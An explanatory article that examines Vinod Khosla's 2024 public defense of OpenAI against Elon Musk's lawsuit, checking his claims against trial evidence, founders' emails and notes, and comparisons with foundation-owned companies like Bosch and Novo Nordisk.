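# Vinod Khosla's public defense of OpenAI against Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit

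## The lawsuit and Khosla's first response

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on 29 February 2024. He had helped found it as a nonprofit, and he accused it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of giving up its charitable mission for profit. Vinod Khosla responded two days later on X, which Musk owns, calling the suit sour grapes. Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and founded Khosla Ventures, the first venture capital firm to invest in OpenAI, which put in $50 million in 2019. Over the next few days he also defended OpenAI's for-profit arm and its closed models, and on 6 March he returned to Musk's conduct in a longer thread. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and the emails, private notes and testimony that came out along the way make it possible to check much of what Khosla said.

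### OpenAI's structure and Musk's part in it

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, a corporation that has no shareholders and must spend its money on its stated purpose rather than pay out profits. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, laid out the undisputed history in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), published by FindLaw. The founders thought that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They wrote that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". In this dispute, open sourcing means publishing code or trained models for anyone to use. The founders also ruled out running OpenAI for anyone's private gain.

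Musk and Altman became co-chairs, and Musk was among the largest donors from the start. He gave about $38 million, most of it in quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million of it as rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. In 2017 the founders came to believe that AGI would cost more than donors would ever give, and they fell out over how to raise the money and who would have control. Musk stopped the quarterly payments that year. On 20 February 2018 he resigned from the board, saying he would continue to donate and advise. He kept paying the rent, which came to just under $10 million more.

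Thirteen months after Musk left the board, OpenAI created what it called a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) described the structure in an announcement that day. Investors and employees could earn a return if the company succeeded, but only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $1 million could take out at most $100 million. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor signed an agreement putting the mission ahead of returns, even if that meant losing their whole stake. OpenAI named two investors in the announcement, the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman (who also sat on the nonprofit's board) and Khosla Ventures.

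An OpenAI representative later testified that the company's profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors had to receive that much before the nonprofit got its share of the rest. OpenAI also moved its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that the new company employed most of its staff, but it left out the overall size of the cap and the intellectual property transfer.

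In his March 2024 posts, Khosla was defending OpenAI as a capped-profit company. OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. This is a company with ordinary shareholders whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of it.

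### What Musk claimed in February 2024

Musk filed the first suit in California Superior Court in San Francisco. He alleged breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices, Quartz reported. The contract was what he called the Founding Agreement, which he described as the founders' commitment to build AGI for the benefit of humanity rather than for profit and to share the work openly. He said OpenAI had broken it through its partnership with Microsoft, and he asked the court to order OpenAI to open its research and technology to the public.

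Two of Musk's grievances, the Microsoft partnership and the end of open publication, were closely connected. When Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest its first $1 billion, it also obtained a one-year exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could not release that model as open source during that year. By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion.

The contract claim was the weak part of Musk's complaint. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption discloses no agreement with him. In October 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers made him choose between overlapping theories, he dropped his implied contract claim and kept one for unjust enrichment, so a jury never heard the contract theory that had led the news in the week of Khosla's posts.

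### The posts of 2 March 2024

Khosla posted several times that day. He wrote that his firm had known Altman since OpenAI's early days and would "fully support him and the company", and that the lawsuits were "a massive distraction from the goals of getting to AGI and its benefits". The investor Marc Andreessen replied that Khosla was lobbying to ban open source, and the two began a separate argument about open and closed models. The American Bazaar's *Khosla accuses Musk of exhibiting “sour grapes” behavior by suing OpenAI* (2024) reproduced another post, in which Khosla called the accusations against OpenAI baseless and said that his firm had written the first venture check and had never felt misled.

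That last remark is first-hand testimony, but about a different transaction. Khosla Ventures invested in a for-profit company in 2019, on written terms that spelled out the cap and the nonprofit's control. Musk's complaint concerned what the founders had told a donor before any such company existed. Altman's honesty with an investor in 2019 would not establish whether the founders were honest with Musk in 2015 or 2017.

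Khosla's post about Musk himself drew the most attention. He detected "a bit of sour grapes", which he attributed to "not getting in early enough, not staying committed and now a rival effort". The rival effort was xAI, the AI company Musk had unveiled the previous July. "Like they say if you can't innovate, litigate," Khosla went on, adding that the "Elon of old" would be "building with us to hit the same goal". He openly identified himself with OpenAI by writing "us".

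Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly interpreted the suit much as Khosla did, telling staff in an internal memo that Musk's claims might stem from regret about no longer being involved with the company.

But the first of Khosla's three reasons was false. Musk had been involved in OpenAI from its first day as a founder, co-chair and major donor, while Khosla had arrived more than three years later. Jason Calacanis, an angel investor and podcast host, objected, "not getting in early enough?! he was a founder!" Quartz reported that Musk replied beneath Calacanis's post, "Vinod doesn't know what he is talking about here." Many others made the same objection, and NDTV reported that Khosla issued his correction in response to them. He blamed the mistake on a "supply chain error on wording" and now wrote that Musk "got in early and bailed early", when things got difficult and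 the mission needed "real scale money" to be of any benefit to society.

Khosla presented this as a fix to the wording, but it changed his argument. He had first claimed that Musk missed a good investment and resented the people who had not, and he now claimed that Musk had been there at the beginning and left when the bills grew. He accused Musk of envy both times, but the second account can be checked against when Musk stopped paying and the reasons he gave. It is roughly right on the dates, although Musk kept paying the rent until September 2020. Khosla added that OpenAI could not have kept to its mission without very large sums of money, which is an argument for the for-profit arm and has little to do with Musk's character.

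The correction also weakened Khosla's argument, because an early donor might have standing to complain about what became of OpenAI, while someone who came late would not. The state attorney general usually enforces charitable gifts in California, but Gonzalez Rogers later ruled that Musk could sue as well, because he had given the money and, by his own account, set terms for its use. The fact that Khosla first got wrong and then conceded was therefore the one that allowed Musk to sue. The corrected post gives a reason to doubt Musk's motives, but it doesn't answer his legal complaint, since a donor's early departure, even for poor reasons, doesn't release the people who stayed from promises they had made to him.

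### From the state suit to the 2026 verdict

Musk withdrew the San Francisco suit in June 2024 and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August. In April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers split it into two phases. The first covered the claims about the charity, and the second covered antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. The first phase then lost several claims before trial, starting with the contract claim in October 2025. In January 2026 the judge dismissed two of the claims against Microsoft, which Musk had added as a defendant, but refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. On 24 April, three days before the trial began, she let Musk abandon his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

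That left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a third against Microsoft for aiding them. The main claim against the first three was that they had breached a charitable trust by taking assets given for a charitable purpose and using them for something else. Such a trust exists only if the donor gave for a specific purpose. Musk said he had given his money on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it remain open source. OpenAI's lawyers said he had set no conditions, and that a gift to a charity's general funds creates no such trust. The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had kept a benefit they had obtained at Musk's expense and had no right to.

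By this stage Musk wanted much more than open publication. According to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland before an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge could adopt or reject. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

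Under the statute of limitations, Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, starting when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. He filed in August 2024, so the claim was too late if he knew enough before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Altman had sent him a term sheet for it in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, with a note that "Reid and Vinod" had led the first round. Musk answered neither message, but on the day OpenAI announced the company, he asked Altman to be explicit that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

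Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little. The order on FindLaw gives this some support. In it, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the profit cap or the extent of the transfer of assets out of the nonprofit. Musk said he understood what had happened only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which closed in January 2023. The judge thought the dispute was close enough to need a jury, and the jury sided with OpenAI.

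The jury decided only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). It did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) notes that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, the argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a competing business.

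Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality", which understates the result. The jury had to decide what he knew, or should have known, and when, and its answer contradicts his testimony on the point. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the decision substantive and said it confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", which was close to what Khosla had said in 2024. The jurors may well have believed this, but their finding did not depend on why Musk sued.

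Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested from the bench that an appeal would be difficult, because the deadline depended on a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Through the summer of 2026, reporters covered his plan to appeal but no appellate ruling. On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate all claims still without a final judgment, including the antitrust claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

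## Khosla's claims about Musk's motives and conduct

In his corrected post, Khosla had said only that Musk left when things got difficult. He gave a fuller account on 6 March 2024 in a numbered thread of at least eleven posts, most of which Ananya Gairola reproduced for Benzinga. He wrote that Musk had promised to cover any shortfall in OpenAI's first $1 billion of donations, but "reneged" because OpenAI would not merge with Tesla. He said Musk was now suing to soothe "a bruised ego because no one wanted him running" OpenAI. He also wrote "you can't sue your way to AGI!", adapting Musk's earlier remark to Jeff Bezos that Bezos couldn't sue his way to the moon. Other posts dealt with OpenAI's corporate structure and closed models. Khosla ended by praising Musk's work at Tesla and SpaceX.

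### The emails behind the thread

Khosla could draw on new material. A day earlier, OpenAI (2024) had published its own history of its relations with Musk, which was signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues and included some of Musk's emails. In November 2015 Musk had urged the others to announce a $1 billion commitment and written, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In February 2018 he had forwarded a proposal that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", calling it exactly right. That December he had told them to raise billions a year immediately "or forget it". OpenAI also said that in 2017 Musk had wanted majority ownership of a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive, and that he had withheld money during the talks.

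Khosla's thread covers the pledge, the Tesla merger, the quarrel over who would run OpenAI, Musk's insistence on far more money, and an email exchange about openness. Khosla put the pledge in quotation marks, but he had combined two of Musk's sentences into a phrase Musk never wrote, "cover whatever of the initial $1B anyone else doesn't provide".

Khosla's claim about Musk's ego and his line about suing were his own, and OpenAI later said similar things. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) released a second batch of emails and told Musk in the same post, "You can't sue your way to AGI." Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes" at the trial. Khosla's account of what happened in 2017 closely matches OpenAI's, but he was largely repeating it, so he adds little evidence for it.

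*'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an interview Khosla gave to Fortune in early March 2026, some weeks before the trial. Khosla said Musk seemed to want OpenAI "like a private fiefdom, with him in charge", and had been "holding the team" hostage. He also said that he "wasn't privy" to the internal battles and that listeners should take his account "with a grain of salt". His firm committed its money in 2018, after the worst of the quarrel in autumn 2017, so the people involved in the quarrel are better sources.

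### The $1 billion pledge

Khosla was right that Musk gave far less than he had offered. In the full email, which came out in the litigation, Musk wrote "This is real" between the $1 billion figure and the promise to cover the rest. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked him about it on the witness stand, Musk replied that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that "Without me, it would not exist." After the judge told him to answer the question, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." In 2023 he had posted on X that he had given $100 million.

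It is less clear that Musk broke a promise. He made the offer while discussing what figure to announce, because he worried that $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending, and he set no schedule for paying. By November 2017 he was complaining that he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash, and that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. Brockman recorded this in private notes, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes at length. Musk had a fair grievance against the other donors, but he had offered to cover exactly what they failed to pay.

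On 20 September 2017, Musk told his co-founders that they could do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Khosla counts this as reneging, but the message is also contemporaneous evidence that Musk tied his money to OpenAI's remaining a nonprofit, which he later had to prove in court. The evidence is imperfect because Musk had already given most of the money by then and, five days earlier, had arranged for a for-profit company to be registered as OpenAI's proposed future structure.

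### Control, Tesla and Musk's exit

In the thread, Khosla said Musk broke the pledge because the Tesla merger failed, but the dates don't fit. According to OpenAI's own chronology, Musk proposed the merger only after talks on a for-profit had collapsed in September 2017, and he had already cut off his funding when he proposed it. Musk's desire for control explains the timing better, and Khosla gave that reason instead in the 2026 interview, adding "as far as I can tell".

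There is good evidence that Musk wanted control. That September, Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent of the new company. Musk proposed to appoint four directors himself, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", since the board would grow to 12 or 16 people and his influence would fall to about a quarter. He also told the jury that new investors would soon have diluted his majority.

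Sutskever and Brockman did not trust that. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he had shown in the talks how much such control mattered to him. Nine minutes later Musk sent the email cutting off his funding. OpenAI later said that he also wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI, but it made these claims as his opponent in the lawsuit.

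Khosla's "private fiefdom" is therefore close to what two of Musk's co-founders feared at the time. The emails show that Musk wanted to run and control the company at the start, but not whether he would have given up control. Khosla contrasted the fiefdom with the public benefit company OpenAI is today, but the company registered for Musk in 2017 was also a public benefit corporation. The founders could not agree on who would run it.

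He also left Altman out of his account. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they didn't understand why the CEO title was so important to him and that his stated reasons kept changing. They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their own decisions, and that they "did not speak our full truth during the negotiation".

Musk has given several reasons for leaving OpenAI. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would cut his involvement to near zero unless things changed. Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026) notes that when he resigned the next month, he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI. At the trial he put more weight on his distrust of his co-founders. "I felt like they had not been honest with me," he said, as quoted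 in The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*. He testified that they had broken agreed terms, and that he came to think they wanted a for-profit in which they would own as much as possible.

These reasons are compatible with each other and with Khosla's. Musk could have left OpenAI because he had failed to get control of it, thought it would lose to Google and distrusted his partners.

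Khosla overstated the damage when he asked in the thread why Musk had chosen to "pull the plug and leave them stranded". Reid Hoffman did have to cover salaries for a time in 2017. But according to OpenAI's own account, Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraise in mid-January 2018, before he left. He kept paying the rent after leaving. In December 2018, Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, though that estimate may have included the first investors' money. OpenAI lacked the billions it thought AGI would cost, but it could still pay its staff.

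### Brockman's notes

Khosla portrays Musk as having walked out on colleagues who had done nothing to drive him away, but Brockman's notes make that hard to accept. Musk's lawyers obtained the notes in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Lichtenberg reports that in September 2017 Brockman wrote of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In his notes of 6 November, after a breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", their shorthand for a public benefit corporation, and that "the true answer is that we want him out".

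Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit. He wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", because they had still wanted a for-profit, only without him. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt".

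The timing of Brockman's concession about honesty affects how damaging it is. Lichtenberg places it after a November meeting at which Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would make it close to a confession. In the longer text that OpenAI published, the line comes before Brockman's account of a meeting with Musk, and it looks more like a prediction of what Musk could fairly say if they went ahead. OpenAI says Musk had asked for a formal commitment, including two more board seats for himself and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time. According to OpenAI, the two never accepted his terms because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and convert later. "No one ever lied to Elon," OpenAI wrote. OpenAI chose the extracts and left a gap between the two passages, but the wording favors its reading.

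Even so, the notes count against the founders. Sixteen months later OpenAI had a for-profit company and Musk had no part in it, much as Brockman had foreseen. Musk was also reassured before and after that November. On 22 September 2017 Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit. On 31 January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, who was still on the board, that OpenAI must try its "best to remain a non-profit".

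OpenAI answers that Musk and his staff knew what the two men preferred. In the same January email, Brockman told Musk of a "very large appetite for investments", and a charity cannot issue shares to investors. OpenAI also says that Musk agreed that month to a $10 billion sale of digital coins through a for-profit subsidiary, then turned against the idea. So Musk had reason to know that a for-profit was still possible, but what his co-founders told him about the nonprofit differed from what Brockman privately hoped for. Brockman also recorded that Sutskever thought forcing Musk out would be morally wrong, and they kept Musk on the board until he resigned.

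Khosla could not have known about the notes in March 2024. But OpenAI published these extracts seven weeks before his Fortune interview, in which he still described Musk as the one holding the others hostage.

### Rivalry and the bruised ego

The trial strengthened Khosla's point about the rival company. Under questioning, Musk conceded that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI. He said he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". He had also testified that OpenAI kept its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. When Savitt pressed him on this, he said it depended on the cap, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

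Musk's competition with OpenAI began before xAI. While he sat on OpenAI's board, he helped recruit its scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla, and he told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, in an email that he had no problem with pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff. When Savitt showed the jury that email, Musk said, "I believe it's a free world." xAI later sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

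But Musk was complaining about OpenAI before he had xAI to protect. On 23 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT came out, he texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion, and called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and reminded him that he had turned down OpenAI's offer of shares, the obvious way to profit from its success. Yet Musk also described his donations as "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding", which is how investors count their stakes. Khosla's "sour grapes" is a fair guess at the tone of that message.

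Musk's demands leave his motives unclear. He asked for any award to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself, but as a competitor he could still have gained a great deal from winning. A win might have forced OpenAI to return to a nonprofit structure, which would have derailed its plans to sell shares to the public, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* noted.

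Khosla's line about suing one's way to AGI fits the first suit best, because Musk asked the court in that suit to open OpenAI's research to everyone, including xAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the time that he wanted to "lay unearned claim to the fruits" of an enterprise he had abandoned, and they feared he would use discovery to get at its technology (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*). The remedies he sought by 2026 could have slowed OpenAI down but would not have advanced xAI's own technology. Khosla acknowledged on Bloomberg Technology that Musk was also hiring great people and building technology, "which is the right way to compete" (CEOInterviews, *Vinod Khosla on Elon Musk lawsuit*).

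### What a bad motive can prove

Musk's main claim could have been true even if Khosla was right about all of this and Musk sued out of wounded pride to hurt a competitor. The claim depended on whether Musk gave his money on particular terms and on what the defendants did with the charity's assets, and his feelings in 2024 don't change either. A donor's failure to pay all of a pledge also doesn't release the charity from conditions attached to the part it received. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't need to consider why he sued.

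Motive mattered in this case because much of it rested on witnesses' word. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear on whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that nobody had produced a decisive document two weeks into the trial, and that the judge said the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". A juror could reasonably trust Musk's memory of old conversations less because he owned a rival to OpenAI, but would then have had to discount Altman's and Brockman's testimony too, since they could lose their jobs.

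Documents from the time are less affected by this problem. Brockman wrote his notes for himself, years before any lawsuit, and had no reason to invent a concession in Musk's favor. His notes deserve more weight than anything Khosla or Musk said in 2024.

The American Bazaar quoted Khosla as saying that his firm had never felt "misled by Sam or the company", but his firm's deal was different from Musk's. The remark still has some bearing on the trial, because Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty in general, and a satisfied business partner is mild evidence that Altman is honest. But Samuel Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Fortune that a donor who dislikes how a charity spends his money can usually only stop giving, unless someone lied to him when he gave. Musk gave mainly in 2016 and 2017, before Khosla had invested.

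Khosla also had little reason to feel misled, since the change Musk objected to was the one that allowed Khosla Ventures to invest. Musk knew less than Khosla about the terms of that change, though that may be partly his own fault. He testified that he had read only the first page of certain documents sent to him, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. That testimony weakens his complaint more than Khosla's satisfaction with his own deal does.

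## Khosla's case for a for-profit arm and closed models

Khosla's thread of 6 March 2024 also defended OpenAI on grounds unrelated to Musk's character. He argued that OpenAI could not have pursued its mission without investors and that it was right to stop publishing its best work.

### The capital argument

Khosla argued that building AGI costs billions of dollars a year, more than donors will give. Investors might provide that much, but they want a return, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell them. In his view, OpenAI therefore needed a company that could take their money, with the nonprofit in charge of it. He called this "the only way to keep the non-profit mission" in a post that Gairola reproduced.

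Musk's emails about money and a for-profit entity show that he had accepted most of this long before he sued. OpenAI raised roughly $135 million in donations as a nonprofit, including his. The premise about cost has held up well. Gordon reported in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (March 2026) that OpenAI had just closed a $110 billion funding round, roughly 800 times the donation total.

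Musk did not attack the for-profit company OpenAI created in 2019 in his first suit. He alleged in his *Complaint* (2024) that OpenAI had initially set up its for-profit entities "to facilitate and fund" the nonprofit's mission. He dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4 secret and, on his account, turned the model over to Microsoft for commercial use. At the trial, he similarly accepted the capped investments of 2019 and 2021, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He told the jury that a for-profit could help the nonprofit, but "it can't become the main thing", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026).

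Khosla was defending the part of OpenAI's history that Musk objected to least. The need for capital explains why OpenAI created a company, but not why the profit cap had to be so high or why almost all the nonprofit's intellectual property had to move into the company. Musk also argued that if OpenAI's conduct was lawful, investors would learn to start with a nonprofit, fund the research with tax-deductible donations, and move the results into a for-profit once they worked. That objection is about fairness to donors and taxpayers, and it would apply even if OpenAI had no other way to pay for its research.

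Khosla's "only way" also depends on the unstated assumption that OpenAI had to be one of the organizations building AGI. OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit humanity, whoever builds it. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's later changes, concludes that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. Musk is badly placed to make this argument, since he wanted a rival to Google more than anyone. But a smaller lab funded by donations could have served the mission in some other way, and OpenAI chose not to be one.

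### Foundation-owned companies

Khosla wrote that a nonprofit owning part or all of a for-profit "isn't unique" to OpenAI. He named fourteen other examples, including Bosch, Ikea, Rolex, Mozilla, Patagonia and Novo Nordisk. He was right that such arrangements are well established, but most of them came about very differently from OpenAI's.

Robert Bosch founded his engineering workshop in Stuttgart in 1886 as an ordinary business. When he died in 1942, his will described three possible ownership structures, and his executors chose one built around a charity, according to stewards.gr. The charity now holds 94 percent of the company's capital, Bosch reports, and the company and a Bosch family firm hold the rest. But the charity doesn't run the business. It transferred its voting rights to a separate trust to keep philanthropy and business apart, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch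 Constitution*.

OpenAI transferred a charity's staff and intellectual property to a company in which private investors had a claim on the profits. A donor could object to that, whereas Bosch had no donors, and the transfer there was of a private fortune to a charity. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is a closer comparison because a nonprofit created the company, but that nonprofit kept all the shares.

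Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, is a better example for Khosla because it has outside shareholders. A foundation controls it through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which has 28.1 percent of the shares and 77.3 percent of the votes. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*, the foundation's unlisted shares carry ten times as many votes as the ordinary ones, and its articles require it to keep a controlling interest. A charity can evidently raise money on the stock market and keep control of the company.

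But the charity's reason for wanting control matters. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, two law professors, Eldar and Ørberg, distinguish between companies that a nonprofit owns for income and companies it controls so that the business itself will serve a social purpose. They put Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Rolex in the first group. These companies try to make money much as their competitors do, and their foundations give some of it away. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, awarded about 10 billion Danish kroner in 2024.

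OpenAI's nonprofit had a different job before 2025, which was to control the company and decide how AGI was developed, even where that meant less profit. Ikea's owners seldom have to choose between selling furniture and their charitable purpose, but OpenAI's nonprofit might have had to hold back the company's main product. Investors in such a company always have a reason to oppose that kind of restraint, and Eldar and Ørberg think American law has few safeguards against their influence. Khosla's list shows that nonprofit ownership can last, but it provides little evidence about whether a nonprofit can resist investors when its mission conflicts with profit.

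### What changed in 2025

Khosla's comparison fits OpenAI better now than when he made it. Eldar and Ørberg write that the October 2025 recapitalization appears to move OpenAI toward the income-producing model, because the nonprofit now holds ordinary stock and plans to spend the proceeds on health, disease research and protecting society from AI's risks.

| | Charity's financial stake | Who controls the company | Outside investors |
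|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | 94% of the capital | A separate trust | None beyond the founding family |
| Novo Nordisk | 28.1% of the shares | The foundation, with 77.3% of the votes | Stock market shareholders |
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | About 2%, by 2023 reports, plus all profit above the caps | The nonprofit's board | Yes, with capped returns |
| OpenAI, from October 2025 | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough | Directors whom the foundation appoints | Yes, with ordinary stock |

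At the closing, the foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. On paper, this made the foundation the richest charity in the United States (HistPhil, 2025). Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

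The foundation kept the power to appoint every director of the company and to replace them at any time. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did much to secure these terms. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

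But the foundation lost a good deal compared with the 2019 structure. It used to manage the company, and the mission used to outrank profit in every decision. Now the directors can weigh the mission against shareholders' interests on matters other than safety and security. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain points out that AGI is no longer reserved for the nonprofit to govern or excluded from Microsoft's license.

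At the closing, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so if they used the foundation's power to dismiss company directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. By contrast, the Novo Nordisk Foundation nominates only two members of its drug company's board and supports an independent majority. Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* make a similar comparison, adding that the Novo Nordisk Foundation gives away large, predictable sums every year.

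The recapitalization complicates Khosla's argument about capital. He had said that OpenAI took investors' money in order to keep the nonprofit mission. Nineteen months later, OpenAI cited the need to raise capital as a reason for a structure that bound the company less tightly to that mission. A lab that needs more money can always use the same argument to justify giving investors better terms.

### Khosla and the nonprofit board

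Khosla had shown little support for nonprofit control when OpenAI's board used it to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Khosla posted that his firm wanted Altman back and would support whatever he did next. Within days, Khosla published an article in The Information headlined "OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence".

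He wrote there that "the wrong boards can damage companies" and blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophe from AI. He ridiculed the job title of one director, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. He thought the best companies were those led by founders like Altman. But the board had given Altman's lack of candor as its reason for firing him, and had not mentioned the dangers of AI.

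Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes a nonprofit "defanged" by rich men, including Khosla. That exaggerates Khosla's role, since Microsoft had much more leverage, but he was on the winning side.

Less than four months later, he defended the same structure, arguing that it had kept OpenAI's mission alive. The two positions are compatible, because someone can approve of an institution and still think the people running it made a terrible decision. But OpenAI had given most of its board seats to people with no financial stake so that they could overrule founders and investors. If founders should lead, as Khosla believes, such a board has very little to do. He seems to have valued the structure mainly as a way to raise money for a mission he believed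 in, and to have seen the board's independence as a risk.

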